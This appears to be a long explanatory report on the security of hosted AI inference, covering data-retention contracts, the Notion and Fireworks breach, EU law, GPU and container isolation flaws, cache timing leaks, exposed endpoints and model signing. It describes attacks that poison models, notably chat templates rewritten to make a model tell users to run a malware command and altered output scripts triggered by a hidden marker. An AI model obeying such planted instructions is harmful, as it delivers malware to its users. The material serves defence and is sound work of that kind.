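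| Mistral AI | On supported endpoints | Agents, batch files, conversations, uploaded files and preview models |

These services are excluded because they have to store data, such as files or past conversations, to work. A customer can move from a covered service to an excluded one by changing a line of code, so its engineers need the list of exclusions as much as its lawyers do.

Providers usually store ordinary requests to monitor for abuse. Without zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it needs them to prevent harm. An approved customer can still lose ZDR for particular models after written notice. In some cases OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs that its staff may review only if the law requires it, and in others staff may read whatever its classifiers flag. ZDR can also be switched off for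 a single project, so a customer should check the setting in each project. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system for customers who object to retention. It keeps the text in storage the customer controls, and its automated checks look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert.

Caching is a smaller exception. Fireworks AI may hold prompt data for several minutes in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. OpenAI may store encrypted cache data on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, even with ZDR on. The contract should also cover security logs explicitly. MiniMax's security system stored URLs from ZDR requests, and if a clause mentions only "prompts and responses", the parties could disagree about whether it covers a URL taken from a prompt.

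A legal hold, an order to preserve evidence for a court case, overrides a promise to delete. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers because it had never stored their text. A short retention period does not give this protection, since a court can extend it. The contract should require the provider to tell the customer about any legal hold, where the law allows.

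A contract clause that specifies a region may cover data storage but not processing. OpenAI offers local storage and processing in the United States and Europe, and for some models in the United Arab Emirates. In seven other countries, including the UK, Canada and Japan, it promises only local storage, so a British firm that selects the UK may have its prompts processed abroad. A customer worried about foreign courts should insist on a clause that says data will be processed in the chosen region, as well as stored there. The regional option adds 10% to the price of newer models and doesn't cover account data, usage statistics or anything the customer's software sends to third parties.

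The customer wants notice before the provider adds a subprocessor, enough time to object, and a right to leave without penalty if the provider goes ahead. It also wants each promise to bind the company that runs the model, which is harder to confirm when buying through a reseller. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells access to several developers' models, explains OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) policy to its customers and warns that some endpoints may still store limited data. A customer of such a reseller should ask whether ZDR is active on the account that carries its traffic.

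Contracts are often weakest on the model itself. A customer that has tested a particular model should ask for a dated version name and enough notice of retirement to repeat its tests on a replacement. For open-weight models, the contract should also state the numerical precision of the weights and require notice before it changes, because a version name alone may not stop a provider from switching to a compressed copy.

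Many providers satisfy an audit clause by sending their SOC 2 report. A stronger clause lets the customer, or an expert it appoints, question engineers and inspect records after an incident. The contract should also require the provider to notify the customer within a set number of hours of suspecting that it has lost the customer's data. If the deadline starts only once the loss is confirmed, the customer may wait weeks for notice.

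### Notion and Fireworks AI

Notion, which makes software that companies use for notes and shared documents, had a retention clause of the kind described above in its contract with Fireworks AI. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort customers' conversations with its AI assistant by subject for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. Fireworks had agreed not to keep the data, but Notion told customers it had learned that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*).

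Notion discovered this because someone stole the data. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they went through that company to reach the machines and took customers' datasets. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that thieves had obtained a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion cut its connections to Fireworks by the following morning and deleted everything it had there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed what the thieves had taken. Notion wrote to affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the theft.

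The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion said that for most of these, nothing outside a conversation's text identified who had written it. That is limited reassurance for anyone who had pasted in a contract or password. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a further notice, more than a week after the first, about exposed API keys for other companies' services.

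According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks says that inference has zero data retention (ZDR) by default and that it found no evidence of leaked inference traffic, prompts or outputs. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, said that batch jobs depend on stored files, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026). An account-wide ZDR setting blocks these jobs, but it is off by default and does not erase files already uploaded, which customers have to delete themselves.

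Both companies could be telling the truth. Notion calls its Insights work "classification jobs", which suggests batch processing. If so, its contract may have banned data retention while its engineers were using a service that requires it. Fireworks' documentation said that zero data retention excluded the Batch API. A court might still hold Fireworks to the contract, but that would not undo the theft of the conversations.

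The episode also shows how little assurance a customer has when a service depends on a chain of suppliers. Notion's listing in Slack's *Data retention policy* cited SOC 2 Type II audits of its databases and zero data retention at its model providers. Fireworks AI also directed customers to audit reports. Those reports may have been accurate about the systems they covered, but a Notion customer was relying on Notion, Fireworks and a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and had a contract only with Notion.

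### What the law entitles a customer to receive

European law gives business customers the clearest rights. If prompts contain personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a written contract with the provider. The provider needs the customer's permission to use subprocessors, either for each one or in general with notice of changes. It must hold them to the same data protection duties, allow audits, and supply the information needed to show that it complies. After a breach, it must tell the customer "without undue delay". The customer normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its regulator, which is a good reason to negotiate a firm deadline for the provider's notice.

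Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to publish which jurisdiction the infrastructure behind each service falls under, and to describe how they prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data held in the EU. Hosted inference probably counts as a cloud service under the Act.

The EU AI Act covers the model more than the infrastructure that runs it. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to provide documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, its input limits, the technical requirements for integration and the source of the training data. Under this rule,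 developers need not disclose whose GPUs run the model or who stores the prompts. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", and a company that only hosts someone else's weights normally has no obligations under this rule.

The Act also places a separate duty on suppliers to companies that build high-risk systems, such as software that prices life insurance. These suppliers must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the companies need to comply with the Act. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems.

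Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have more leverage through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must state where the supplier processes and stores data, require notice before that changes, set conditions for subcontracting and oblige the supplier to help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The firm may use certificates and audit reports such as SOC 2, but under the detailed rules it can't rely on them alone indefinitely. These duties fall on the financial firm, so a supplier can refuse the terms, but the firm then can't lawfully buy the service. Several firms may share one audit, which can help a small insurer dealing with a large provider.

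The United States has no general federal equivalent. Health and financial rules require certain contract terms, and state laws require notice of some breaches, but most business customers get the terms they negotiate.

### How far to rely on a contract

A contract can cover things that no technical test can, including the provider's staff, backups, subcontractors and future conduct. It gives the customer grounds to sue the provider if it breaks the terms, and the customer's insurer may ask to see it before paying a claim. Large providers also have a reputation to protect and a legal department that will object if engineers ignore signed promises. For most customers with moderately sensitive data, a well-drafted contract with a solvent company is probably worth more than any single technical check.

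Many standard contracts cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, so a customer that spends $40,000 a year and loses $2 million in a leak would recover at most 2% of its loss. The cap also weakens deterrence. If improper data retention had a 5% chance of being discovered, the provider's expected payment to that customer would be at most $2,000. Customers with valuable data should ask for a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality and check that the provider has insurance to cover it.

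More fundamentally, a customer can't see whether the provider is doing what it promised. Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that ZDR agreements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. Kang is developing a technical alternative, so he has a reason to stress the weakness, but Notion's experience supports his argument. If the thieves had chosen another target, Notion might never have learned that Fireworks still held its customers' conversations.

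A customer can reduce this risk by using its audit rights before anything goes wrong. It can send a few requests containing a unique phrase through each service it uses, wait until any permitted retention period has expired, and ask the provider to search its storage, logs and backups for that phrase. It should also list the files in its own account. The search might help an honest provider find and delete a forgotten batch file or debugging log before someone steals it, though a dishonest provider could hide copies.

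## Security weaknesses in containers, orchestration and shared GPUs

GPUs are expensive, so providers run several customers' work on the same machines and rely on software to keep it apart. If that software has a flaw, one customer may be able to exploit it to see another's prompts, even if the provider honours its contract.

The risk depends on what other customers can do. Those who can only send text to a model have few ways to attack the machine that runs it. The security company Wiz, in *NVIDIAScape*, considers the risk greatest where customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. An inference provider that accepts only prompts may still rent its GPUs from a cloud where other customers run containers. Some providers also let customers upload models, which can contain code.

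### How a container separates programs

A container is one or more ordinary programs running under restrictions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these restrictions in two main ways. Namespaces limit what the programs can see, so a serving engine can see its own files, processes and network connections but not those of other containers. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the programs can use, which stops one customer from using up what the others need.

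All the containers on a machine share one kernel. A Linux kernel accepts several hundred kinds of request from programs, and a mistake in handling any of them may let a program escape its restrictions. An attacker who escapes can often take over the whole machine and read every other container's files and memory.

Each virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only one virtual machine and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to escape it. The hypervisor also exposes far fewer functions to attack than a kernel does. Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that providers should put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, between customers. Many providers run containers inside virtual machines, so the customer should ask whether two customers ever share a virtual machine.

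### What a GPU adds to the risk

To use a GPU, a container needs access to the GPU's driver, part of which runs in the shared kernel. The security company Quarkslab found two flaws in NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver that allowed an ordinary program to read and write kernel memory. Most of the driver's entry points accept calls from unprivileged users, so a container with a GPU can reach a lot of complex kernel code that other containers can't. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 driver flaws and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026).

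A second piece of software, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, connects each container to the GPU. It has had several flaws, which can be very serious because the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host machine and processes container images that a customer may have written.

| Flaw | Versions affected | What a malicious container could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | Reach the host's file system |
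| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | Take full control of the host |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | Run code, gain privileges and alter data |

The 2024 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit was a timing error, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. An attacker could swap something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* describes a way around that fix. Wiz found the 2025 flaw, which let settings inside a container image influence a program that the toolkit ran with administrator rights on the host. NVIDIA rated its severity 9.0 out of 10.

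The 2026 flaw is another timing error. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reports that NVIDIA published it on 1 July and that it also affects versions up to 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Version 1.19.1 of the toolkit fixes it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* scores the flaw at 8.5 and offers no workaround for anyone who can't update. OffSeq, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, had no record of anyone exploiting it by mid-November, though a careful attacker might have gone undetected.

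Virtual machines reduce these risks without removing them. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's software for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines, which could have let one of them compromise the hypervisor. Attackers can also exploit the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, they access some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers used Rowhammer on a workstation card to take control of the host machine, despite the error correction that should catch such flips. The largest datacentre GPUs use a different kind of memory, so the result may not apply to them, but some cheaper providers rent out workstation cards.

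### The breach at NHN Cloud

In late 2026, attackers used a GPU driver flaw against NHN Cloud, a commercial provider that runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The company dates the first intrusion attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, according to a Chinese television report, 央视's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026). According to the company's 6 December notice, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, an attacker used the flaw to get into a container, malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor communicated with an outside system.

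NHN Cloud has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. A driver flaw could provide a route because the driver runs in the host's kernel. But ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company also disabled the API of a compromised management tool. The attacker may therefore have reached the hypervisors through management software.

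NHN Cloud isolated the affected systems, installed patches, replaced credentials and gave customers two network addresses to look for in their logs. A match would be a reason to investigate, but the attacker may have used other addresses, so the absence of a match would not rule out an intrusion. By 8 December the company had not confirmed any leak of personal data or named the flaw. If the flaw was one of those NVIDIA disclosed on 30 September, a fix had been available for 60 days when the attack began.

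### How the orchestrator spreads a breach

If the orchestrator gives a container too many privileges, an attacker may not need a flaw in the kernel or the driver. The Kubernetes control plane is a small group of programs that decide which containers run on which machines. It also stores secrets, such as database passwords and the keys to the storage that holds model weights. Kubernetes does not encrypt these secrets in its own database by default, although the large clouds usually encrypt the disks underneath.

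Each container has a service identity, and by default Kubernetes places a token for that identity inside the container. The program running there can use the token to send commands to the control plane, within the permissions its operator has granted. Working out which permissions a program needs takes time, and the program will fail if one is missing, so a hurried engineer may grant far too many.

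Suppose Calder, an invented inference provider, lets customers upload their own fine-tuned models. A malicious customer uploads a file that runs code inside a serving container and finds the container's access token. If the token can read secrets throughout the cluster, the attacker can get the password to the database where Calder keeps other customers' batch files. If it can start new containers, the attacker may be able to start one with access to the host's files. Every component has worked as designed, and a SOC 2 auditor who sampled Calder's change approvals might have found no problems with them.

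Researchers from Wiz used a similar method against Hugging Face in 2024. They uploaded a model containing hidden code, which ran when Hugging Face's inference service loaded it. From inside the container, they obtained the identity of the machine running it and used it to gain wider access to the cluster, which could have put other customers' models and data at risk. The two companies fixed the problem together. Wiz also reports using container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at two other hosts, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

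Criminals look for the same weaknesses. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an installation of Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. The attackers probably bypassed its login through a known flaw, then created a workflow that ran their own commands. The operator had given Kestra's container access to the control socket of Docker, the software running all the containers on that machine. The attackers could use this access to read the settings of neighbouring containers, where operators often put passwords and cloud keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

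### Weaknesses in model-serving software

Model-serving software usually has management routes, which are addresses administrators use to load models, change settings or view statistics. Operators sometimes leave these open to everyone. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* explains that on an open server running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, a stranger can delete models or create new ones with their own instructions. The owner would get altered answers and might never find out why.

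Gateways are more valuable targets because they hold the keys to other services. Bifrost is a gateway that connects applications to many model providers. If its operator had switched off authentication for management, anyone could run commands on the server, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). Version 2.1.0 of the affected component fixes this.

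Microsoft also investigated an attack on LiteLLM, another gateway. The attackers read the gateway's environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), which included the database's address and password. They used these to copy records that could contain model providers' keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They then added their own login key so that they could return.

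In a third case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program for answering questions from documents, so that it sent them each new provider key an administrator entered. An operator who replaced stolen keys through the same program would have sent the attackers the replacements too. After a break-in, operators should rebuild the system from a clean image before entering new keys.

Loading a model file can also run unsafe code. Files in Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can contain instructions that run when a program loads them. Other models come with code that the serving engine downloads and runs if the operator allows it. The safetensors format stores only numbers and some descriptive text. A provider that accepts customers' models should require such a format or load each model in a virtual machine that no other customer uses.

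#### Caches that reveal other people's prompts

A serving engine can keep the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, someone can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send the guess and measure the delay. A fast response suggests that the guess was right.

An attacker may be able to guess a missing detail in a standard form this way, though not a whole letter. Suppose an insurer's prompts all start with the same known sentence followed by a six-digit policy number, which the engine handles as two three-digit tokens. Guessing the whole number at once could take a million attempts. If the timing reveals a match after each token, the attacker needs at most 1,000 attempts for each half. Ordinary variation in response times makes this harder, as do engines that match only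 larger blocks of text. Kang cites research on prompt leaks through shared caches, and separate work on engines that reuse the wrong cache entries. In a bad case of wrong reuse, data left over from one patient's record could affect the answer to another customer, even though the program accessed only memory it was allowed to use.

The remedy is to keep a separate cache for each customer. This loses some speed, mainly when different customers use the same long instructions. A customer can test for sharing without the provider's help by opening accounts for two separate organisations and sending the same long, unique document from the first account and then the second. It then compares the second account's delay before the first word with the delay for new documents of the same length. Some APIs also report how many tokens came from the cache, which should be zero for the second account if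 the caches are separate. A consistent speed-up over a few dozen repetitions is good evidence of sharing. The absence of a speed-up is weaker evidence of separation, because the two requests may have reached different machines.

#### Data left in GPU memory

Programs often release GPU memory without erasing it. The driver or the GPU should clear that memory before another program can read it, but this has not always happened. LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast area of memory on some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs. Researchers used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. They did not find it on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested.

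When one serving engine handles many customers, only the engine's own code keeps their data separate. Clearing memory between programs doesn't help, because the engine keeps the same memory and reuses it for each request. A provider that moves a whole GPU from one customer to another should first reset it or overwrite its memory.

### What the scan of 36,769 endpoints measured

The Mysterium VPN scan that Paganini reported in September 2026 found an HTTP authentication gate on only 2% of the endpoints, or about 735. This does not establish that strangers could use the other 36,000.

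A server with an HTTP authentication gate normally demands credentials before it returns anything. Many programs instead show everyone a login page, which a scanner records as a successful response, or reveal their name and version to anyone but require a key to run the model. A scanner that looks only for the gate would count both kinds as unprotected. Some of the endpoints may also be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

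The sample is also skewed. Scanners recognise AI software by its responses to unauthenticated requests, so a server that returns nothing without a password is harder to identify and may not be counted. Servers on private networks don't appear at all. The 2% figure therefore describes only the servers that a scanner could reach and recognise, and the share of all AI servers with proper protection must be higher.

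Sending a server a request gives better evidence. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. In an earlier study, Cisco found over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers and judged that about 20% were serving models open to unauthorised use. These samples differ from Mysterium's, but they suggest that the share of visible servers that strangers can use is closer to 25% than 98%, though even 25% would be thousands of machines.

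Totals vary even more, because each team counts different things. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) covers only one program. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that Censys, which scans the whole internet, looked for 43 AI tools and found them at more than 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The growth is more informative than any of the totals, assuming Censys counted the same way both times.

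The problem is partly due to Ollama's design. Its developers have repeatedly rejected contributions that would add a password or key check, according to LeakIX, and advise operators to put a separate proxy in front of it. That division of work is reasonable, but an operator who skips the proxy has no protection.

Authentication does not protect a gateway that accepts a publicly known key. Wiz tried the example administrator key from LiteLLM's documentation, "sk-1234", on 3,074 exposed gateways, and 294 accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). A scan that checked only whether gateways required authentication would have counted those 294 as protected, even though the example key gave access to their owners' provider keys.

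### Checks in the customer's own cloud account

A customer that runs a model on rented machines can inspect most of its own configuration. The large cloud providers offer tools for this, and one engineer can probably check a small deployment in a day or two.

| Area | What to check |
|---|---|
| Images | The cluster accepts images only from approved sources, and no serving container has administrator rights, the host's files or the Docker socket |
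| Permissions | No serving container's identity can read secrets across the cluster or start other containers |
| Network | Only the intended address answers from outside, and GPU machines can connect only to the destinations they need |
| Logs | The cloud account and orchestrator record administrators' actions, and store the record where those administrators can't erase it |
| Keys | Each team has its own key with a spending limit, and provider keys sit in a secret store |

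The image policy can also require valid signatures, which depend on the checks in the next section. The customer should start restricting permissions with the serving engine, which rarely needs to contact the control plane. If the engine doesn't need that access, the customer can stop Kubernetes from giving it a token.

The customer should test network exposure from an outside connection, because a configuration file may not match what is actually reachable. The test should include the addresses of monitoring services as well as the model's address. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that NVIDIA's monitoring service was reachable from the internet on hundreds of GPU servers, so anyone could crash it. Limiting outgoing connections is also worthwhile, because it makes it harder for an intruder to send out stolen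 data. These limits can also block the lookups that turn names into network addresses, so the customer should try them on a test machine first.

An alarm that goes off when a serving engine or gateway starts a command shell is useful, because these programs have little reason to start one in normal use. The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case started shells repeatedly.

A customer that rents a whole virtual machine with a GPU assigned to it usually installs the GPU driver and can patch it. If the customer rents only a container, the provider controls the driver, but the customer can usually still read its version with NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` command and compare it with the fixed version in NVIDIA's latest bulletin. The customer can't inspect the hypervisor, the cloud company's control plane or the other tenants.

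### Questions for the provider of a managed API

A customer that buys only an API can see almost none of this, so apart from running the cache test, it mostly has to ask the provider. Specific questions help because an engineer can answer them quickly if the provider has done the work. If it hasn't, a salesperson will have trouble answering them.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
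| Who else can run code on the machines that serve us? | A list that covers the landlord's other tenants and customers who upload models |
| What separates customers? | The boundary by name, such as separate virtual machines, and any services where it is weaker |
| How fast do you patch GPU drivers and the container toolkit? | A deadline in days, the versions now running and the date of the last update |
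| Can customers share a cache? | Separation by organisation, how the engine enforces it and how long entries last |
| What happens to GPU memory before another customer gets the GPU? | A named step, such as a reset, and what happens if it fails |
| What could an intruder do from inside one serving container? | The container's permissions, and the results of an outside test that started from there |

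A provider that says only "We use industry-standard isolation" has answered none of these questions. It may fairly refuse to publish its network diagram, but it can usually share the summary of a penetration test under a confidentiality agreement. The customer should check whether the testers started inside a container, as a malicious tenant would, or only tried to get in from the internet.

A customer can ask on what date the provider finished installing the driver fixes of 30 September 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing to researchers, tells administrators to update shared GPU machines first and warns that some updates require a restart. A provider loses money while a busy GPU restarts, so it has a reason to wait. A provider that tracks its machines can look up the date, and if it answers in writing, the customer can hold the provider responsible if the date turns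 out to be false.

Dedicated hardware removes some of the risk at a much higher price, since the customer pays for the GPUs even when they are idle. The contract should define "dedicated", because it may mean a copy of the model that serves only one customer, on a GPU inside a machine whose other seven GPUs serve other customers. Even a whole machine usually shares its gateway, orchestrator and logging system with the provider's other customers. For the insurer's letters, a separate virtual machine and a separate cache would probably be enough. A customer with more valuable secrets should ask for the whole machine and a list of everything that remains shared.

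## Checking where model files and container images came from

A customer that runs an open-weight model on rented machines chooses the weights and software itself, so it can check both before running them. Most of the tools are free, and an engineer can probably automate the checks in a few days. The order of the checks matters because a signature or scan is useful only if it applies to the exact files that will run.

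### Fixing the exact version

The name of a model file or container image doesn't reliably identify its contents. The owner of a Hugging Face repository can replace a model file and keep its name, and the publisher of a container image can move a tag such as `latest` to a different image. The customer should request a model by the hash of a particular revision and an image by its SHA-256 hash, record the hash of every file, and keep its own copies in case the originals disappear.

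Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a campaign called Mir2k that depended on changing files after release. The attackers uploaded two models in GGUF, a format popular for running models locally, and hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of each file, where programs that load GGUF files ignore it. Days later, they rewrote the models' chat templates, the small programs that turn a conversation into the text a model reads. The new templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacked the hidden program. A customer that had pinned the earlier version would not have received the new templates but would still have had the malware on its disk.

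A customer can also pin the wrong repository. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) reports that a repository posing as an OpenAI release delivered password-stealing malware and recorded 244,000 downloads before it was removed. Attackers can inflate download counts, so there may have been far fewer victims, and a high count is no evidence that a repository is genuine. If a developer deletes its account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, software that fetches the model by name will get the new owner's files. Following a link from the developer's own website is safer than searching the hub.

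### Verifying the publisher's signature

A model is usually a folder of files, and small ones such as the chat template can change its answers as much as the weights can. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends a single signature over a manifest, a list of every file with its hash.

Some publishers sign only a model's weights, which leaves the files distributed with them unprotected. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the model alone and altered two accompanying text files, a script that handles the model's output and a settings file. The script changed the output only when a marker hidden in its code matched a value in the settings file, so someone inspecting either file alone would have had trouble seeing the problem. The method worked with fifteen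 models. A signature on the weights would have remained valid, but checking the folder against a signed manifest of the original would have exposed both changes.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard format for signed manifests, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduce in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format. A publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but a thief who copies that key can sign malware for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys:

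1. The publisher logs in with an account it already has, such as a Google or GitHub account.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate linking the public key to that account, which expires after about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the private key.

A customer may verify the signature years later, after the certificate has expired. The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

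Someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign files, but the public log, Rekor, makes this easier to discover. Rekor hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and so on until one hash covers the whole log. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could detect the change. To confirm that an entry is in a log of a billion entries, a customer needs only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Publishers can watch the log for signatures made in their name, but a fraudulent signature may go unnoticed if they don't.

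The customer must also know which account should have signed the files. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity and the login service as inputs. The customer should get these from the developer's website or contract, not the model's page, because an impostor can put a valid signature on its own files and name its own account on that page.

### A failed check after one changed file

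Suppose the insurer wants to run a model from Northlake, the imaginary developer from earlier. Northlake hashes the five files in its folder, writes the names and hashes into a manifest and signs it as `release@northlake.example`. A month later, an intruder gets into Northlake's account on the hub and adds a line to the chat template, telling the model to end every summary with a link to a fake claims website. The insurer then downloads the folder, checks the signature on the manifest and hashes the files. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

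| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model-00001.safetensors` | 91c4…7e | 91c4…7e | Match |
| `model-00002.safetensors` | 3fa8…02 | 3fa8…02 | Match |
| `config.json` | c06d…b9 | c06d…b9 | Match |
| `tokenizer.json` | 58e1…4d | 58e1…4d | Match |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 7d0e…a3 | b41c…66 | **No match** |

One mismatched hash fails the whole model, even though every byte of the weights is correct. The intruder could replace the old hash in the manifest with the new one, but then Northlake's signature would no longer match the manifest. He could sign the new manifest from his own account, but the insurer expects a signature from `release@northlake.example`. His best option is to delete the signature and hope that the insurer accepts unsigned models.

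Hashing a terabyte of weights at two gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes, and less if the program hashes several files at once. CoSAI recommends checking the files after the download and again just before the serving engine loads them, since someone could alter them in between.

This procedure would not have helped if the intruder had also controlled Northlake's signing account or had changed the template before Northlake signed it. Developers can reduce the second risk by signing as soon as training ends and again at release.

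### How many publishers sign

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which according to CoSAI made NGC the first major hub to do this at scale. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. Elsewhere, signing is up to each publisher, and experience with ordinary software suggests that many won't sign. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on only 9.65% of about 400,000 code changes that users had pushed to popular projects.

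If a model has no signature, the customer can compare its files' hashes with those the developer publishes somewhere other than the download page, such as the developer's own website. A hash on the download page is much weaker evidence, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

### Checking how the software was built

A signature on a container image shows who released it, but the publisher may have built it from code that differs from the public source. Build provenance addresses this with a signed record stating, for example, that a certain build service produced the image with a given hash from a specific version of the source code. Many projects write this record as an in-toto statement, a standard format for making claims about files identified by their hashes. The OpenSSF manifest uses the same format.

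SLSA, a framework from the OpenSSF, grades how hard it would be to falsify the build record.

| SLSA build level | What the producer does | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies a build record | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that signs the record | Altering the record or the software after the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from it | Tampering during the build, including by the project's own staff |

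The customer should check that the record names the right source repository and a build service the customer trusts. Even level 3 establishes only that the image came from that source code, which may contain a backdoor. For model weights, a build record would have to cover the training data and code. A customer can't check such a record by repeating a training run that cost millions of dollars, so it mostly has to trust what the developer recorded, though others can't alter the record.

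With a reproducible build, the customer doesn't have to trust the build service. Anyone who builds the same source in the same environment gets the same bytes, so independent people can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Developers first have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of the build. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that after about a decade of work, over 96% of packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, are now reproducible.

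Outsiders cannot rebuild closed software because its source code is secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a partial remedy called an attestable build. A trusted execution environment (TEE) compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the code's hash to the compiled program's hash.

### When quantisation breaks the link

Many customers run a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights at lower precision. Quantisation changes almost every byte, so the developer's signature on the original doesn't apply to the copy. The person who made the copy, often a volunteer unconnected to the developer, can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it. A dishonest volunteer could sign a backdoored copy.

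In principle, a customer could repeat the quantisation and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none contained enough information to do this. Only 19 listed the release of the quantisation software that the publisher had used, and none included a full description of how the publisher had compiled it.

They then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four of the better-documented repositories. They matched one using only the published information, and seven on an ordinary x86 processor after supplying two missing details. These were the precision of each group of weights, which varied within a file, and whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which round slightly differently. Turning this merging off made different machines produce identical files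 in most of the tests, with almost no loss of quality. So the problem looks fixable if publishers adopt one compiler setting and publish a few more details.

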